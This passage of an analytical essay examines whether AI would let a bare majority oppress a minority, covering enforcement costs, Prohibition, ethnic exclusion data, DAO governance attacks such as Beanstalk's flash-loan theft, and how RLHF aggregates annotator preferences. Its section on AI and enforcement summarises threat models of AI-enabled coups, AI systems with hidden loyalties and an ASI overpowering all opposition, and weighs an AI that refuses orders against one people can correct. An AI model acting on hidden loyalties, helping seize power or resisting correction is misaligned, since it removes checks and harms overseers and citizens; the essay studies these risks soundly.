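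Extrapolation might change the Catholics' religious beliefs, but that could depend on how the AI's designers defined extrapolation. If they told the AI to correct factual errors and leave people's deepest convictions alone, it would have to classify a belief in hell as one or the other. Even a majority that wished everyone well could then impose a loss that the minority considered grave.

None of this helps with an obedient AI, which would act on people's votes, including whatever mistakes, envy and indifference went into them. For that kind of AI, experiments on how people vote now are a better guide than hopes about what they would want after long reflection.

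## Enforcement and what it costs to impose a decision

A majority that feels no sympathy for the minority and fears no later vote still has to make people comply. Cederborg's fourth premise removes this obstacle by assuming the 51 can carry out their decision at no cost. James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian lawyer and judge, thought majorities get their way because of the force behind them.

### Counting heads

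In *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), an attack on Mill, James Fitzjames Stephen wrote that we "agree to try strength by counting heads instead of breaking heads". He thought minorities give way because they know they are outnumbered, not because they have changed their minds.

In *The Force of Majority Rule*, Vermeule reconstructs this as a bargain. If the two sides fought, the larger one would usually win and both would suffer. Voting gives the majority what it would have won anyway, with less harm to itself, and spares the minority a violent defeat. Nobody has to believe that the majority is right. Both sides keep to the bargain because of how they expect a fight would go.

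Stephen limited his claim to "great national questions", on which a clear majority knows what it wants and goes on wanting it. On other questions, people pay little attention, which leaves room to protect minorities. Vermeule adds that minorities have ruled for most of history, because they can have more money, more weapons or better organisation, and because large groups struggle to act together.

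The argument also fits a bare majority poorly. As Vermeule notes, two people will usually beat one, but 1,002 people have no real advantage over 1,001. Frederick Lanchester's model of combat, from the First World War, roughly describes a fight between 51 people and 49. Each side loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number of opponents still fighting. If everyone fights equally well, the winning side ends with the square root of 51² − 49², or about 14, survivors. The majority wins but loses about 37 of its 51 members, far too many for a policy worth 1 unit to each of them.

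Oliver Wendell Holmes, a justice of the US Supreme Court, concluded from this view that if the dominant group will get its way whatever the law says, the government should let it do so with the least harm to society. Vermeule calls this the least-cost principle and tests it on the situation in the American South of Holmes's day, where a judge who refused to convict an innocent black defendant might only have left him to a lynch mob. Under the principle, the judge should apparently convict him. Holmes himself, however, refused to accept trials dominated by mobs. Vermeule objects that the principle depends on the majority's wishes being fixed, although the law can change them over time.

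The principle is also weak when the majority's wish is mild. Holmes had in mind people who would go ahead whatever it took. The 51 in the running example would not, so making oppression easier for them would increase it, not just make it less wasteful.

### A simple model of enforcement

Suppose that each member of the majority backs a policy only if the benefit to them is at least their share of the enforcement cost. In the running example, that benefit is 1. If the 51 split a total cost of C equally, each pays C/51, so they drop the policy once C is above 51. If taxes spread the cost equally across all 100 people, each pays only C/100 and the limit rises to 100, with the 49 paying nearly half the cost of their own oppression.

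The burden of enforcing a policy seldom falls equally on its supporters. Police officers risk injury while other supporters stay home. Since only two of the 51 supporters need to change their minds, two officers who each expect to lose more than 1 unit from enforcement can stop the policy, even if the other supporters would lose nothing.

The minority can raise the cost by resisting. To push C above 51, each of the 49 has to inflict slightly more than 1.04 units of cost on the majority. Each stands to lose 100, so they would be willing to give up a lot to do this. But if the minority had only five members and the policy gave 1 unit to each of the other 95, each of the five would have to inflict more than 19 units. One person facing 99 others would have to inflict more than 99.

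In general, a minority of m people in a group of n has to inflict

b × (n − m)/m

per person, where b is the benefit to each member of the majority. Enforcement costs therefore protect a large minority much better than a small one. They might save the 49 in Cederborg's thought experiment, but many of the groups that majorities have actually persecuted were far smaller.

The threat of resistance also has to be believable. Each member of the minority would prefer that others took the risks, and a majority that expects this may impose the policy despite the threat. If the minority then resists, the majority suffers losses in a conflict it would have avoided had it expected resistance.

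### Prohibition

The ban on alcohol in the United States shows how expensive it can be to enforce a lawful decision. The Eighteenth Amendment, which prohibited making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, took effect in January 1920. It had won two-thirds of the votes in both houses of Congress and the approval of three quarters of the states. Far more than a bare majority of legislators had therefore supported it, although there was never a national referendum.

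Many Americans kept drinking during Prohibition. There are no reliable records of illegal sales, so the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated consumption from deaths due to alcoholism and cirrhosis, arrests for drunkenness, and hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis. They concluded that drinking initially fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60–70% of that level within several years.

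The federal government began enforcing Prohibition with only about 1,500 agents for a country of more than 100 million people, and counted on states and cities to do most of the work. Maryland never passed a law to enforce the ban, and New York repealed its own in 1923. The states ended Prohibition in December 1933.

These estimates are indirect, and they suggest that the ban did reduce drinking. The Depression also contributed to its repeal, because governments badly wanted the tax revenue. Drinkers also had advantages that many minorities lack. They lived everywhere, could hide what they were doing, and included police officers, judges and members of Congress. Prohibition is good evidence that majorities have trouble policing private habits, but weak evidence that they have trouble persecuting a group they can easily identify.

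### Why governments and losers keep to the rules

Political scientists call democracy self-enforcing when the people who could overturn it prefer to keep it. Losers have one reason to keep it if they hope to win later, and Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, points out that this would be true even if a country picked its government by tossing a coin. The winners would toss the coin again at the end of their term if refusing would provoke a revolt they wanted to avoid.

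A vote provides information that a coin toss cannot. If people are about equally strong and well armed, the result is what Przeworski calls "a reading of chances in the eventual war". The losers learn how many people oppose them, and the winners learn how many might resist if they took too much.

Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, a working paper that he published in a revised form in 2011, gives a simple model of this idea. There are two parties. Let p be one party's chance of winning an election, q its chance of winning permanent power in a fight, and d the fraction of the country's wealth that the fight would destroy. This party prefers elections if p is at least (1 − d)q. The other party prefers them if its own chance, 1 − p, is at least (1 − d)(1 − q). Both conditions hold when p is between

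(1 − d)q and (1 − d)q + d.

For example, if a fight would destroy a fifth of the country's wealth and the first party would win it 75% of the time, that party has to win between 60% and 80% of elections. Below 60% it would rather fight, and above 80% its opponents would. If a fight would destroy half of the wealth, the range widens to between 37.5% and 87.5%.

A persistent minority has almost no chance of winning an election. In this model, it has no reason to keep the peace unless a fight would be hopeless or the majority gives it one. So a majority that rules alone over people who can fight has a reason to leave them with enough that they won't want to risk losing it in a fight.

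Fearon thinks this model fails to explain why anyone would hold elections. A coin toss would work as well, and two parties that dislike risk would do better with a standing agreement to share. In his own model, a ruler decides how much to give to each citizen and how much to keep. Protesting is a burden on those who do it, and it removes the ruler only if enough people join in. Citizens see what they got but not what others got, so someone whose income falls cannot tell whether the ruler has robbed everyone, and does not know whether anyone else is ready to protest. If small protests also go unnoticed, the only stable outcome is that the ruler keeps everything.

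An election date helps citizens coordinate protest because everyone knows it. If the ruler cancels the vote or openly rigs it, each citizen knows that all the others have noticed, and can expect them to protest too. Election results also combine what individual citizens know about how well the ruler has treated them.

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) sees the protection of rights as a similar problem. Citizens can restrain a ruler only if they react together to violations. Fearon describes a version in which two groups agree to rebel if the ruler violates the rights of either. This works when each group fears that it could be next. A solid majority that controls the government has no such fear and might prefer a share of what the government takes from the minority, in which case the minority has to resist alone.

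Przeworski (2005), in *Democracy as an equilibrium*, argues that democracy survives in rich countries because people on both sides have too much to lose by turning against it. At the time of his earlier essay, no democracy had fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1976, while democracies with incomes below $1,000 per person had an expected life of about eight years. But his model also implies that winners in a rich country can redistribute more income before the losers would rather fight. So even if prosperity makes democracy safer, it may not protect minorities from the majority.

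### How often excluded groups rebel

Some evidence suggests that shutting people out of power is dangerous. Wimmer, Cederman and Min (2009) found that armed rebellions are more likely in states that exclude large portions of the population because of their ethnic background. A minority of 49% would be a large portion.

Political scientists collected more detailed figures on politically relevant ethnic groups in 155 countries from 1946 to 2005. Nearly a hundred specialists helped classify the groups by their access to national executive power. The researchers then counted the years in which an armed conflict with at least 25 battle deaths began in a group's name.

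| Position of the group | Share of years in which a conflict began |
|---|---|
| Shared national power with other groups | 0.33% |
| No national power, but some regional power | 0.24% |
| No national or regional power | 0.60% |
| Deliberate discrimination by the state | 0.93% |

The researchers found that excluded groups were about three times as likely to rebel as groups that shared power, after allowing for differences such as national income and past conflicts. Groups that had lost power within the past two years were at especially high risk. The estimates also imply that a group ten times as large as another had about twice the odds of rebelling. Groups with regional power were no more likely to rebel than those sharing power nationally, which suggests that a majority can lower the risk considerably without giving up control of the central government.

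These risks add up over time. If they stayed constant for 20 years, a group facing discrimination would have about a 17% chance of rebelling at least once, compared with about 5% for a group with regional power. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each member of the majority would lose 50 in a civil war. With the extra 12 percentage points of risk, each would lose 6 on average, which outweighs a benefit of 1. Only about half of the conflicts reached a thousand battle deaths in a year, but even half of that average loss would exceed the benefit.

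This calculation assumes that majorities think 20 years ahead, but many politicians do not. In any given year, fewer than 1% of the groups that faced discrimination started a new conflict, so a government could easily conclude that it had nothing to fear. The researchers also could not exclude groups at random to see what happened. In some countries, the group in power was itself a minority.

The researchers' definition of conflict also leaves out massacres and genocides in which only one side fought, so a group too weak to defend itself could be massacred and still count as peaceful. The data therefore show that strong excluded groups sometimes make oppression difficult, but they cannot show how often majorities oppress weak groups with little resistance.

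### The people who have to carry it out

A majority relies on soldiers, police officers, judges and clerks to arrest, guard or deport people, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet Union tried to seize power, but an elite unit called Alpha declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed after three days.

Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, argue that whether an official takes part in violating rights depends on what other officials are likely to do. Suppose ten police officers have an order to clear a neighbourhood, and each is willing to refuse only if at least three of the others do. They might all obey or all refuse, depending only on what they expect from each other. A human rights law that everybody knows about can change those expectations, because each officer can guess that the others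 also see the order as illegitimate. The law can therefore be useful even if no court is likely to punish anyone for breaking it.

But officials often obey when they could refuse. The historian Christopher Browning studied Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 men that murdered Jews in occupied Poland. Before its first massacre, in July 1942, the commander offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to the task, and only about a dozen stepped forward at once. These men served a dictatorship, so the case is little evidence of how democratic majorities decide. But it shows that officials' consciences can be a weak protection even when refusing carries little risk.

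Soldiers' refusal to carry out orders probably protects a majority against its rulers better than it protects a minority against a majority. Most soldiers in an ordinary army have friends and relatives in the majority and may share its prejudices. They are more likely to hesitate before shooting at people like themselves than before evicting people they despise.

### When oppression was cheap

During the Second World War, the United States government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast and held them in camps. About two thirds were American citizens. President Roosevelt ordered the programme, Congress passed a law supporting it, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). Vermeule treats the programme as an example of a frightened majority getting its way.

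The prisoners were fewer than one in a thousand of the country's residents. In the simple model, each of them would have had to do harm about a thousand times as large as the average American's benefit from the policy to stop it. They had no army and no powerful allies, and most complied. The government still paid for guards, camps and transport, and the country lost the prisoners' work, but none of this came close to stopping the policy.

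Lynching required even less effort from the authorities, because private citizens did the killing and sheriffs and juries often only had to leave it unpunished. People who enjoy taking part can even gain from enforcing a decision, so a majority with enough volunteers may not need reluctant officials at all. In Northern Ireland, too, the unionist majority kept control for decades before serious violence began.

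Majorities have repeatedly oppressed minorities that were small, easy to identify and without allies. It is much harder to find cases in which 51% of a country inflicted enormous harm on the other 49% for a trivial benefit. Enforcement costs plausibly explain part of this, but the same countries usually also had shifting coalitions and conflicting interests, so it is hard to say how much of the restraint came from enforcement costs.

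### What AI does to the cost

The best evidence that AI already makes repression easier comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest with almost three million government procurement contracts. After unrest in an area, its local government bought more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras to use with it.

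It is hard to tell whether the technology then reduced unrest, because governments buy it where they expect unrest. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how common protests are and which governments don't control. Weather that favoured protest was followed by less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition technology than in other places.

This is good evidence of an effect on protests, but the effect falls far short of full implementation, since police still had to find, question and arrest people. Protests may also have fallen because people were afraid rather than content, and the study concerns a one-party state, not a majority that had won a vote. The study still supports the claim that AI can lower C in the simple model, possibly by identifying protesters who would once have been safe in a crowd.

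More capable AI might also replace the people who enforce decisions. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone seizing power has always needed help from many others, who could refuse. AI systems able to do the work of soldiers and officials could make that help unnecessary. They worry about systems loyal to a single leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and small groups that keep the most powerful AI to themselves. Their argument concerns a small group seizing power, but a majority that wanted to oppress a minority would also depend less on willing officials. Some organisations already use software to carry out the results of votes without an official.

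*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, a forum post, makes a stronger claim about artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human. It argues that whoever controls the first ASI could defeat any opposition, including the army and Congress, so democracy would survive only if they chose to keep it. The post assumes this degree of military superiority based on other people's arguments, and nobody has been able to test it.

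One reader objected in the comments that democracies survived the atomic bomb, and that the scientists who built it did not take over. This is reassuring about people's motives but less so about enforcement, because a bomb that can destroy a city cannot collect taxes, guard a prison or single out one family on a street. A government with nuclear weapons still needs thousands of people to do those jobs, whereas a government with an AI might not.

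Another reader doubted that there would be only one such AI. This matters for the 49, because if both sides had equally capable systems, the minority's resistance might be as hard to overcome as it was before AI. The post says that democracy would have a chance if many people controlled AI at every stage of its development and no new system could overpower all the copies of the one before. It adds that this is doubtful, since the best systems need supercomputers and their developers have strong incentives not to share them. Sharing would also give more people the means to cause a disaster.

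### An AI that refuses

Developers could also build an AI that refuses some orders, as a soldier might. Anthropic adopted this idea in its constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing how the company wants its AI model to think and behave. The constitution points out that illegitimate seizures of power have needed the cooperation of many people, and that replacing those people with AI might remove an important check. It therefore says Claude should refuse to help with such seizures, even if the request comes from Anthropic. In judging whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the people holding it gained it through a fair process, remain subject to courts, elections and other checks, and act openly.

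A majority vote to ruin the 49 might pass the test of fair process. It would do worse on the second test if the majority also took away the minority's right to vote or stopped the courts from reviewing its decision. The passage is mainly about small groups taking power, so it offers less guidance about a lawful majority that wants something cruel but leaves elections and courts in place. The constitution's more general instructions about avoiding harm would matter more for such a majority.

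The document describes what Anthropic wants, but it is not evidence that Anthropic's training reliably produces an AI that refuses. A rival developer could also offer an AI that would comply, or Anthropic could change its position.

In Dragu and Polborn's account, many officials each decide whether to obey while guessing what the others will do. Copies of the same AI are likely to make the same decision because they share the same training, so the decision of a few developers would replace thousands of separate human decisions. Acting alike could make refusal much stronger, since no copy would be disobeying alone. It could also remove the check entirely if the training went wrong or somebody altered it.

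A firm refusal also has a drawback. According to the forum post, if an AI protects liberal democracy whatever anyone tells it, people cannot correct mistakes in how its designers defined that task. An AI that people can correct avoids this danger, but whoever can correct it might also remove the protection.

### The majority's own position

Full implementation would reduce C to zero, so each of the 51 would keep the full gain of 1. The minority could no longer protect itself by resisting. The majority would also lose some of its power over rulers, who have accepted majority votes partly because they feared what so many people could do to them.

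Przeworski cites Condorcet's 1785 claim that people adopted majority rule for the sake of peace, because they had to place authority where the force was. Przeworski adds that votes no longer predict who would win a war once fighting becomes a technical job for professionals.

This has already happened to a large extent without destroying democracy. Modern armies could defeat almost any crowd, yet in many countries they obey unarmed civilians, so majority rule does not depend only on the majority's ability to win a fight. But professional soldiers still need food, pay and recruits from the rest of society, and many would refuse to fire on their neighbours, whereas an AI might have none of these ties.

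In Fearon's version of the two-party model, if a group controls an AI that is certain to win a fight and would destroy nothing in the process, then q is 1 and d is 0. The range of p in which both sides accept elections shrinks to a single point, where p is 1, so the group would agree to elections only if it was sure to win all of them. This holds whether the group contains 51% of the population or a dozen people. Its members might still respect elections because they believe in democracy, but they would no longer have a selfish reason to.

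Other checks might not make up for this. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that checks on governors, such as accountability and the ability to correct them, work independently of each other only while the governed can roughly understand what their governors are doing. If an AI with authority were far more capable than the people it governed, these checks would weaken together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee it.

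A sovereign AI whose fixed goal was to do what most people prefer would not have this problem once it was running, since nobody could redirect it. But the majority would rule only because the designers had chosen that goal. If they had chosen another, the majority's numbers would have given it no way to object. An obedient AI would leave the majority even less secure, because whoever controlled the system could ignore the 51 as easily as the 51 had planned to ignore the 49. Members of a majority therefore have a selfish reason to want an AI that refuses to carry out some decisions, including a few of their own.

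## Organisations whose votes are carried out by software

No government has carried out its decisions without officials or enforcement costs, but some organisations come close within a narrow area. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its money on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Members vote on how to spend the money, and when a proposal passes, a program stored on the ledger makes the payment. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, cites an estimate that they hold more than $30 billion.

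### From a vote to a payment

DAOs usually give votes to tokens instead of people, because one person can open many accounts without revealing who they are. As *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) explains, the usual rule is one token, one vote, and people can buy and sell the tokens. A single buyer may therefore hold a majority of the votes.

Typically, a member with enough tokens submits a proposal that spells out the payments it would make. After a short wait, the software records how many tokens everyone holds, and voting stays open for a fixed period. The proposal passes if it gets more votes for than against and enough tokens take part. Anyone can then trigger the program, often after a delay, and it checks the result and moves the money without needing a treasurer's signature.

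Some DAOs are less automatic. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 large ones on Ethereum, a widely used blockchain. Half vote on the blockchain itself, while the rest vote elsewhere and depend on trusted people to carry out the result, usually through a wallet that needs several signatures. These people can block a proposal by not signing.

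### The DAO and the right to split

The first attempt at such an organisation was The DAO, in 2016. In its white paper, *Decentralized Autonomous Organization to Automate Governance* (2016), Christoph Jentzsch complained that people in ordinary companies do not always follow the rules or agree on what they require. He wanted software to enforce the rules. Investors would send ether, Ethereum's currency, and get tokens in proportion. Any token holder could ask for money for a project, and the others would have at least two weeks to debate and vote.

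Larger payments needed a higher turnout. The share of all tokens that had to take part was initially

1/5 + x/3,

where x is the payment as a fraction of all the ether The DAO had ever received. A tiny payment needed a turnout of about 20%, and a payment of everything needed 53.33%. But only a majority of the votes cast had to be in favour, so at the minimum turnout slightly more than 26.7% of the tokens could have won a vote to pay out everything.

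Jentzsch described a "majority robs minority attack", in which somebody with 51% of the tokens could propose to send all the money to themselves and would always win the vote. He thought that many existing protections for minority owners fail because these owners cannot easily take their capital and leave. His solution was to let dissenters split off and move their share of the ether into a new DAO, so that the majority could spend only its own.

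He designed the rules for splitting with a hostile majority in mind. A proposal to split needed only seven days of debate, which gave people time to get out before an ordinary proposal could pass. It had no minimum turnout, so one person could leave alone. It also needed no deposit, because a majority might otherwise have voted to raise it so high that nobody could afford to leave.

Splitting could not protect people who were not paying attention. Jentzsch therefore added a person to this early plan for automatic voting. The Curator controlled the list of accounts that could receive ether, and so could block payments. Because this gave the Curator considerable power, token holders could vote for a new one, and those who disagreed with the result could split off.

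The right to leave also had weaknesses. Hacking Distributed's *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO* (2016) warned of a "stalking attack" against people who tried to withdraw their money by splitting. It also argued that the voting process would suppress opposition while showing support early on. Within weeks, before The DAO had started operating, an attacker took about $50 million worth of ether by exploiting a bug in the code for splitting, a feature meant to prevent theft.

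Most of the Ethereum community responded by adopting a new version of the ledger that undid the theft. Others objected and kept the original, which still runs as Ethereum Classic. The software had carried out the attacker's instructions, but the people running the network's computers could still decide which ledger to use.

### Leaving with one's share

Few people worked on DAOs for some time after the theft, according to the annual report of MolochDAO (2022), an organisation founded in February 2019. MolochDAO's design, which many others copied, has a simpler form of exit called ragequit. Members who dislike a decision can give up their shares and take their portion of the treasury before the decision takes effect. Consensys (2020), an audit of one such organisation's code, gives the default timetable as seven days of voting followed by a seven-day grace period in which the losers can leave.

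Suppose 100 members put in 10 units each, and 51 of them vote to pay themselves 300 of the 1,000 units. If nobody can leave, each of the 51 receives about 5.88 units and keeps a 7-unit share of the remaining 700, for a total of about 12.88. Each of the other 49 is left with 7.

Now suppose the 49 leave during the grace period and take their 490 units. The payment of 300 comes out of the remaining 510, which leaves about 4.12 for each of the 51. Adding the 5.88 each has just received gives 10, which is what each started with, because the payment came entirely from their own money.

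Anyone who fails to leave in time is worse off than before. If 48 of the minority leave and one forgets, that person's share falls from 10 to about 4.23, because fewer people are left to bear the loss. Ragequit therefore works well for attentive members but can increase the danger to inattentive ones, the problem that led Jentzsch to add a Curator.

DAOhaus, which describes how these organisations work, says that ragequit removes the need for a minimum turnout. Any proposal with more votes for than against can pass, because members who oppose it can escape the "tyranny of the majority" by leaving with their money. Gitcoin similarly says that members can fund projects together without having to trust the majority.

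Ragequit works because money is easy to divide and keeps its value outside the organisation. Members who care about a project's future can withdraw their money but must leave the project to the majority. In the running example, ragequit would help the 49 if they stood to lose money in a shared fund, but not if they stood to lose their freedom.

### A majority borrowed for one transaction

Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to keep a stable price, had an emergency rule. According to the security firm Halborn, it let a proposal with two thirds of the votes take effect after 24 hours instead of going through the usual process. On 17 April 2022, an attacker used this rule to empty the treasury.

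The attacker had submitted proposals to transfer Beanstalk's assets, then needed enough votes to pass them. They got the votes with a flash loan, which requires no collateral because the software cancels the whole transaction unless the borrower repays the loan within it. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion, used it to acquire more than two thirds of the votes, carried out the theft and repaid the loan. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million.

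Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* points out that the program followed its own logic. The mistake was that it counted the voting power people had at that instant, not at some earlier date, so a majority that existed for a single transaction was enough. The Paypers quotes Beanstalk's leaders, who also blamed the lack of a measure that could resist flash loans.

The attacker was one thief using borrowed votes, so this case is weak evidence of how a real majority would behave. A higher threshold may not protect anyone if votes are for sale, since the attacker borrowed more. Software that carries out votes automatically would also carry out a miscounted result. Members had no time to leave because the vote and the payment happened together.

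### A vote against one holder

Juno's case is closer to a majority turning on a minority, although the minority was a single investor. Juno is a blockchain in the Cosmos family of networks, and its first tokens went to people who had already committed tokens to Cosmos. Members accused one investor of using many accounts to get far more tokens than intended. By early 2022 one wallet held these tokens, about 3.1 million in all, worth $105.9 million according to the news site Stockhead.

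Proposal 16 called for token holders to cut the wallet's balance to 50,000 tokens, a reduction of more than 98%. According to the proposal, it was "not relevant" whether the holder had gamed the distribution on purpose. Someone claiming to be the holder replied that they were a fund, denied gaming anything and questioned whether others could take an individual's property.

A later vote, on Proposal 20, approved moving about three million tokens to a wallet controlled by the community, as reported in Blockworks' *Juno's DAO Votes To Confiscate $35M in Tokens From Whale*. The $35M figure is smaller than the earlier one because the price of the tokens had fallen sharply. Juno's vote was less automatic than Beanstalk's because the transfer, due on 4 May 2022, depended on the people running the network installing a software upgrade.

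The holder could try to escape by selling, but this offered much less protection than ragequit. Blockworks' *Juno Network Stakeholders To Decide Fate of Whale’s Millions* warned that a sudden withdrawal could wipe out the market for Juno on decentralised exchanges. Selling everything at once would probably have raised far less than the tokens' official value. Buyers are also likely to offer less when they know other holders are voting on a confiscation.

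Whether this was tyranny depends on whether the investor deserved the tokens. If the investor had exploited a loophole, the others were correcting a mistake, but otherwise they were taking nearly everything the investor had in the network. The people deciding also stood to benefit from the answer, and the software could not determine whether their decision was fair.

### Vetoes and the threat to destroy the treasury

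Exit is prominent in The DAO and in organisations like MolochDAO, but many large DAOs also rely on other protections. Pahari and colleagues found that nine of those that vote on the ledger put decisions into effect without delay, so people who use their services have no time to withdraw their assets first. The others wait one to three days. Eleven of the organisations that vote on the ledger let somebody veto proposals.

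There is some evidence that vetoes work. The researchers looked at ten attacks in which somebody acquired enough tokens to try to win a vote. Five failed, and in each of these a trusted person or group could have vetoed the proposal or refused to confirm the result. One of the successful attacks was against an organisation whose vetoer did nothing. Ten cases are too few to measure how much vetoes help, and attackers may avoid organisations that have them.

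Compound, a lending service, had no vetoer in July 2024, when attackers tried to direct part of its reserves to a vault under their control. They had bought tokens through 29 accounts over four months. Their first two proposals failed, but fewer people voted against the third. About 82% of the votes in favour were cast in the last 34 minutes, and the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes out of more than a million. Compound's members later voted to appoint a vetoer. Lido, another DAO, prevents last-minute votes in favour by allowing only votes against a proposal on the last day.

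A vetoer can also stop a proposal that most members want. At Venus, a majority of the votes supported a proposal to take control of the treasury, and the vetoer cancelled it. That probably saved the members' money, but the same power could block an honest reform.

Feichtinger and colleagues describe a stranger defence at Indexed Finance, a nearly abandoned investment project. In November 2023, somebody bought tokens in the project and proposed to take over its remaining funds. Members narrowly defeated the proposal and, fearing another attempt, proposed locking the funds away where nobody could ever reach them. A second attacker then bought even more tokens, enough to win a new vote. But voting on the members' plan had already begun, so the attacker's tokens did not count in that vote, and the plan would take effect before any new proposal could.

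Neither side wanted to lose the money, so they negotiated through messages attached to Ethereum transactions, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. The members had no soldiers or police, but they could make the attacker's victory worthless. This resembles the threat of revolt in the earlier model of enforcement costs, except that the defenders needed only to pass their plan before the attacker could act. They were also lucky, because the attack would probably have succeeded if the second buyer had arrived before voting on the plan began.

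### When there is nowhere to go

These cases show that people who designed automatic voting soon began treating theft by a majority as a problem to design against. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary majorities, because in these organisations one person can own most of the tokens, attackers can buy votes and resell them, and members usually know little about one another. Citizens with one vote each might be kinder, or at least worry more about what their neighbours thought.

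The software also controls very little. As Jentzsch pointed out, a DAO cannot build a product or develop hardware and has to hire people to do so. It can confiscate tokens on its ledger at almost no cost, but it cannot seize a house or imprison its owner. Courts can still act against the people involved. SuperRare, an art marketplace, checks the identity of candidates for its group of trusted signatories, so any who misbehave can be prosecuted.

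When members leave a DAO, their money still has value, other people will trade with them, and the majority no longer has power over them. Members of an entire network can also leave by splitting it, as Ethereum's did. If a sovereign AI governed everything, there might be nowhere outside its control. Leaving with a share would then protect the minority only if the AI also stopped the majority from taking that share back.

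An AI could protect such a share if its designers gave it that rule. The rule would stop a majority from profiting by theft, much as ragequit does in the example of the 100 members. It would also protect people from a majority that wanted to hurt them as an end in itself, as in Cederborg's thought experiment, provided that the majority could not reach them or vote to abolish the rule. A pure Condorcet AI would guarantee neither protection, because it would let people leave only if the majority's favourite plan allowed it.

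People in the minority might find it easier to escape an obedient AI that served only one country. They could emigrate if the majority let them go, another country accepted them, and that country could defend itself. Many would still have to leave behind their homes, jobs and relatives, which are much harder to divide than a treasury.

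## How much weight majorities get in AI systems trained on human preferences

A DAO counts votes under rules that its members can read. Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also combine many people's preferences, but they do it during training and usually treat it as a statistical problem. None of these models is a Condorcet AI, but their behaviour already depends on how much weight their developers' methods give to a majority.

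### From comparisons to a trained model

This kind of training starts with a model that can already write fluent answers. Developers show annotators, the people who judge its work, a prompt and two possible answers, and ask which is better. They use these choices to fit a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B is

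1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A leads by 1, it is about 73%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores until these predicted chances match the annotators' choices as closely as possible.

Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, and penalize it for moving too far from how it behaved at the start. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

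Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey research that examines this procedure as a form of voting. They point out that the procedure treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as random errors about a shared standard. This is reasonable when annotators are checking arithmetic, but there may be no shared standard when they disagree about religion or politics. Giving each answer a single score then settles the dispute in one side's favour.

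### Borda scores and majority labels

If developers had unlimited comparisons and could give each answer any score, the reward model would rank answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score here is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to an answer drawn at random from the same pool.

When the scores fit the comparisons as well as possible, each answer's average predicted chance of winning equals the share of its comparisons that it wins. Since the predicted chance rises with the score, an answer that wins a larger share of its comparisons must have a higher score.

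In the earlier case, 51 people rank X first, Y second and Z last, while 49 rank Y first, Z second and X last. X wins 51% of the time against a rival drawn at random from the other two. Y wins 74.5% of the time, because it gets 49% against X and 100% against Z. The reward model therefore scores Y highest, as the Borda count did. Halpern and colleagues say this scoring favours compromises over answers that a narrow majority loves and others hate. Critics of the Borda count complain that it also favours bland options over distinctive ones.

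Before fitting the scores, many developers also reduce the annotators' choices on each pair of answers to a single label, the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many one-to-one majority contests they win. X now wins two contests, Y wins one and Z wins none, so X comes first.

Using majority labels, which looks like a way of cleaning up noisy data, moves the top score from the compromise to the favourite of 51%, even though the people and their opinions are the same. A Condorcet winner wins all its contests, so it always comes first under the Copeland rule. Majority labels also make a 51–49 split look like a unanimous choice. With only two answers, the fitting process would keep pushing their scores apart until something else stopped it.

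Borda scoring does not reliably protect minorities, though, because its result depends on which answers are in the pool. Suppose Z is a slightly worse version of Y. Without Z, X would beat Y by 51 to 49. Adding Z puts Y first, even though nobody ranks Z first and nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. Adding a slightly worse version of X instead would help the majority. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so such shifts could easily happen by accident. One proposed solution gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but developers then have to decide what counts as close.

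Real reward models also cannot score each answer independently, because they have to score answers that no annotator has seen. They calculate scores from general features of the text, so changing one answer's score changes others. Researchers have proved that this can make a reward model prefer an answer that every annotator thinks is worse. The proof covers a simplified kind of reward model, and later work extended it to more complex ones. It does not establish that this failure is common.

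### How much annotators care

A label, like an ordinary vote, does not record how strongly someone prefers an option, but a set of labels can still carry some information about this if people with little at stake choose inconsistently.

Suppose annotators compare the policy in the running example with no policy, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with d equal to their own gain or loss. The 51 who each gain 1 pick the policy about 73% of the time, and the 49 who each lose 100 practically never pick it, so the policy wins only about 37% of the comparisons. For the policy to win more than half, the 51 would have to pick it more than 98% of the time.

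This protection disappears if the 51 always choose what is better for them, even if only slightly. The survey describes a measure called distortion, which is the greatest total benefit a model could provide divided by the total it actually provides, in the worst case that fits the annotators' choices. Distortion grows as annotators become more consistent, roughly because consistent choices contain less information about how much people care.

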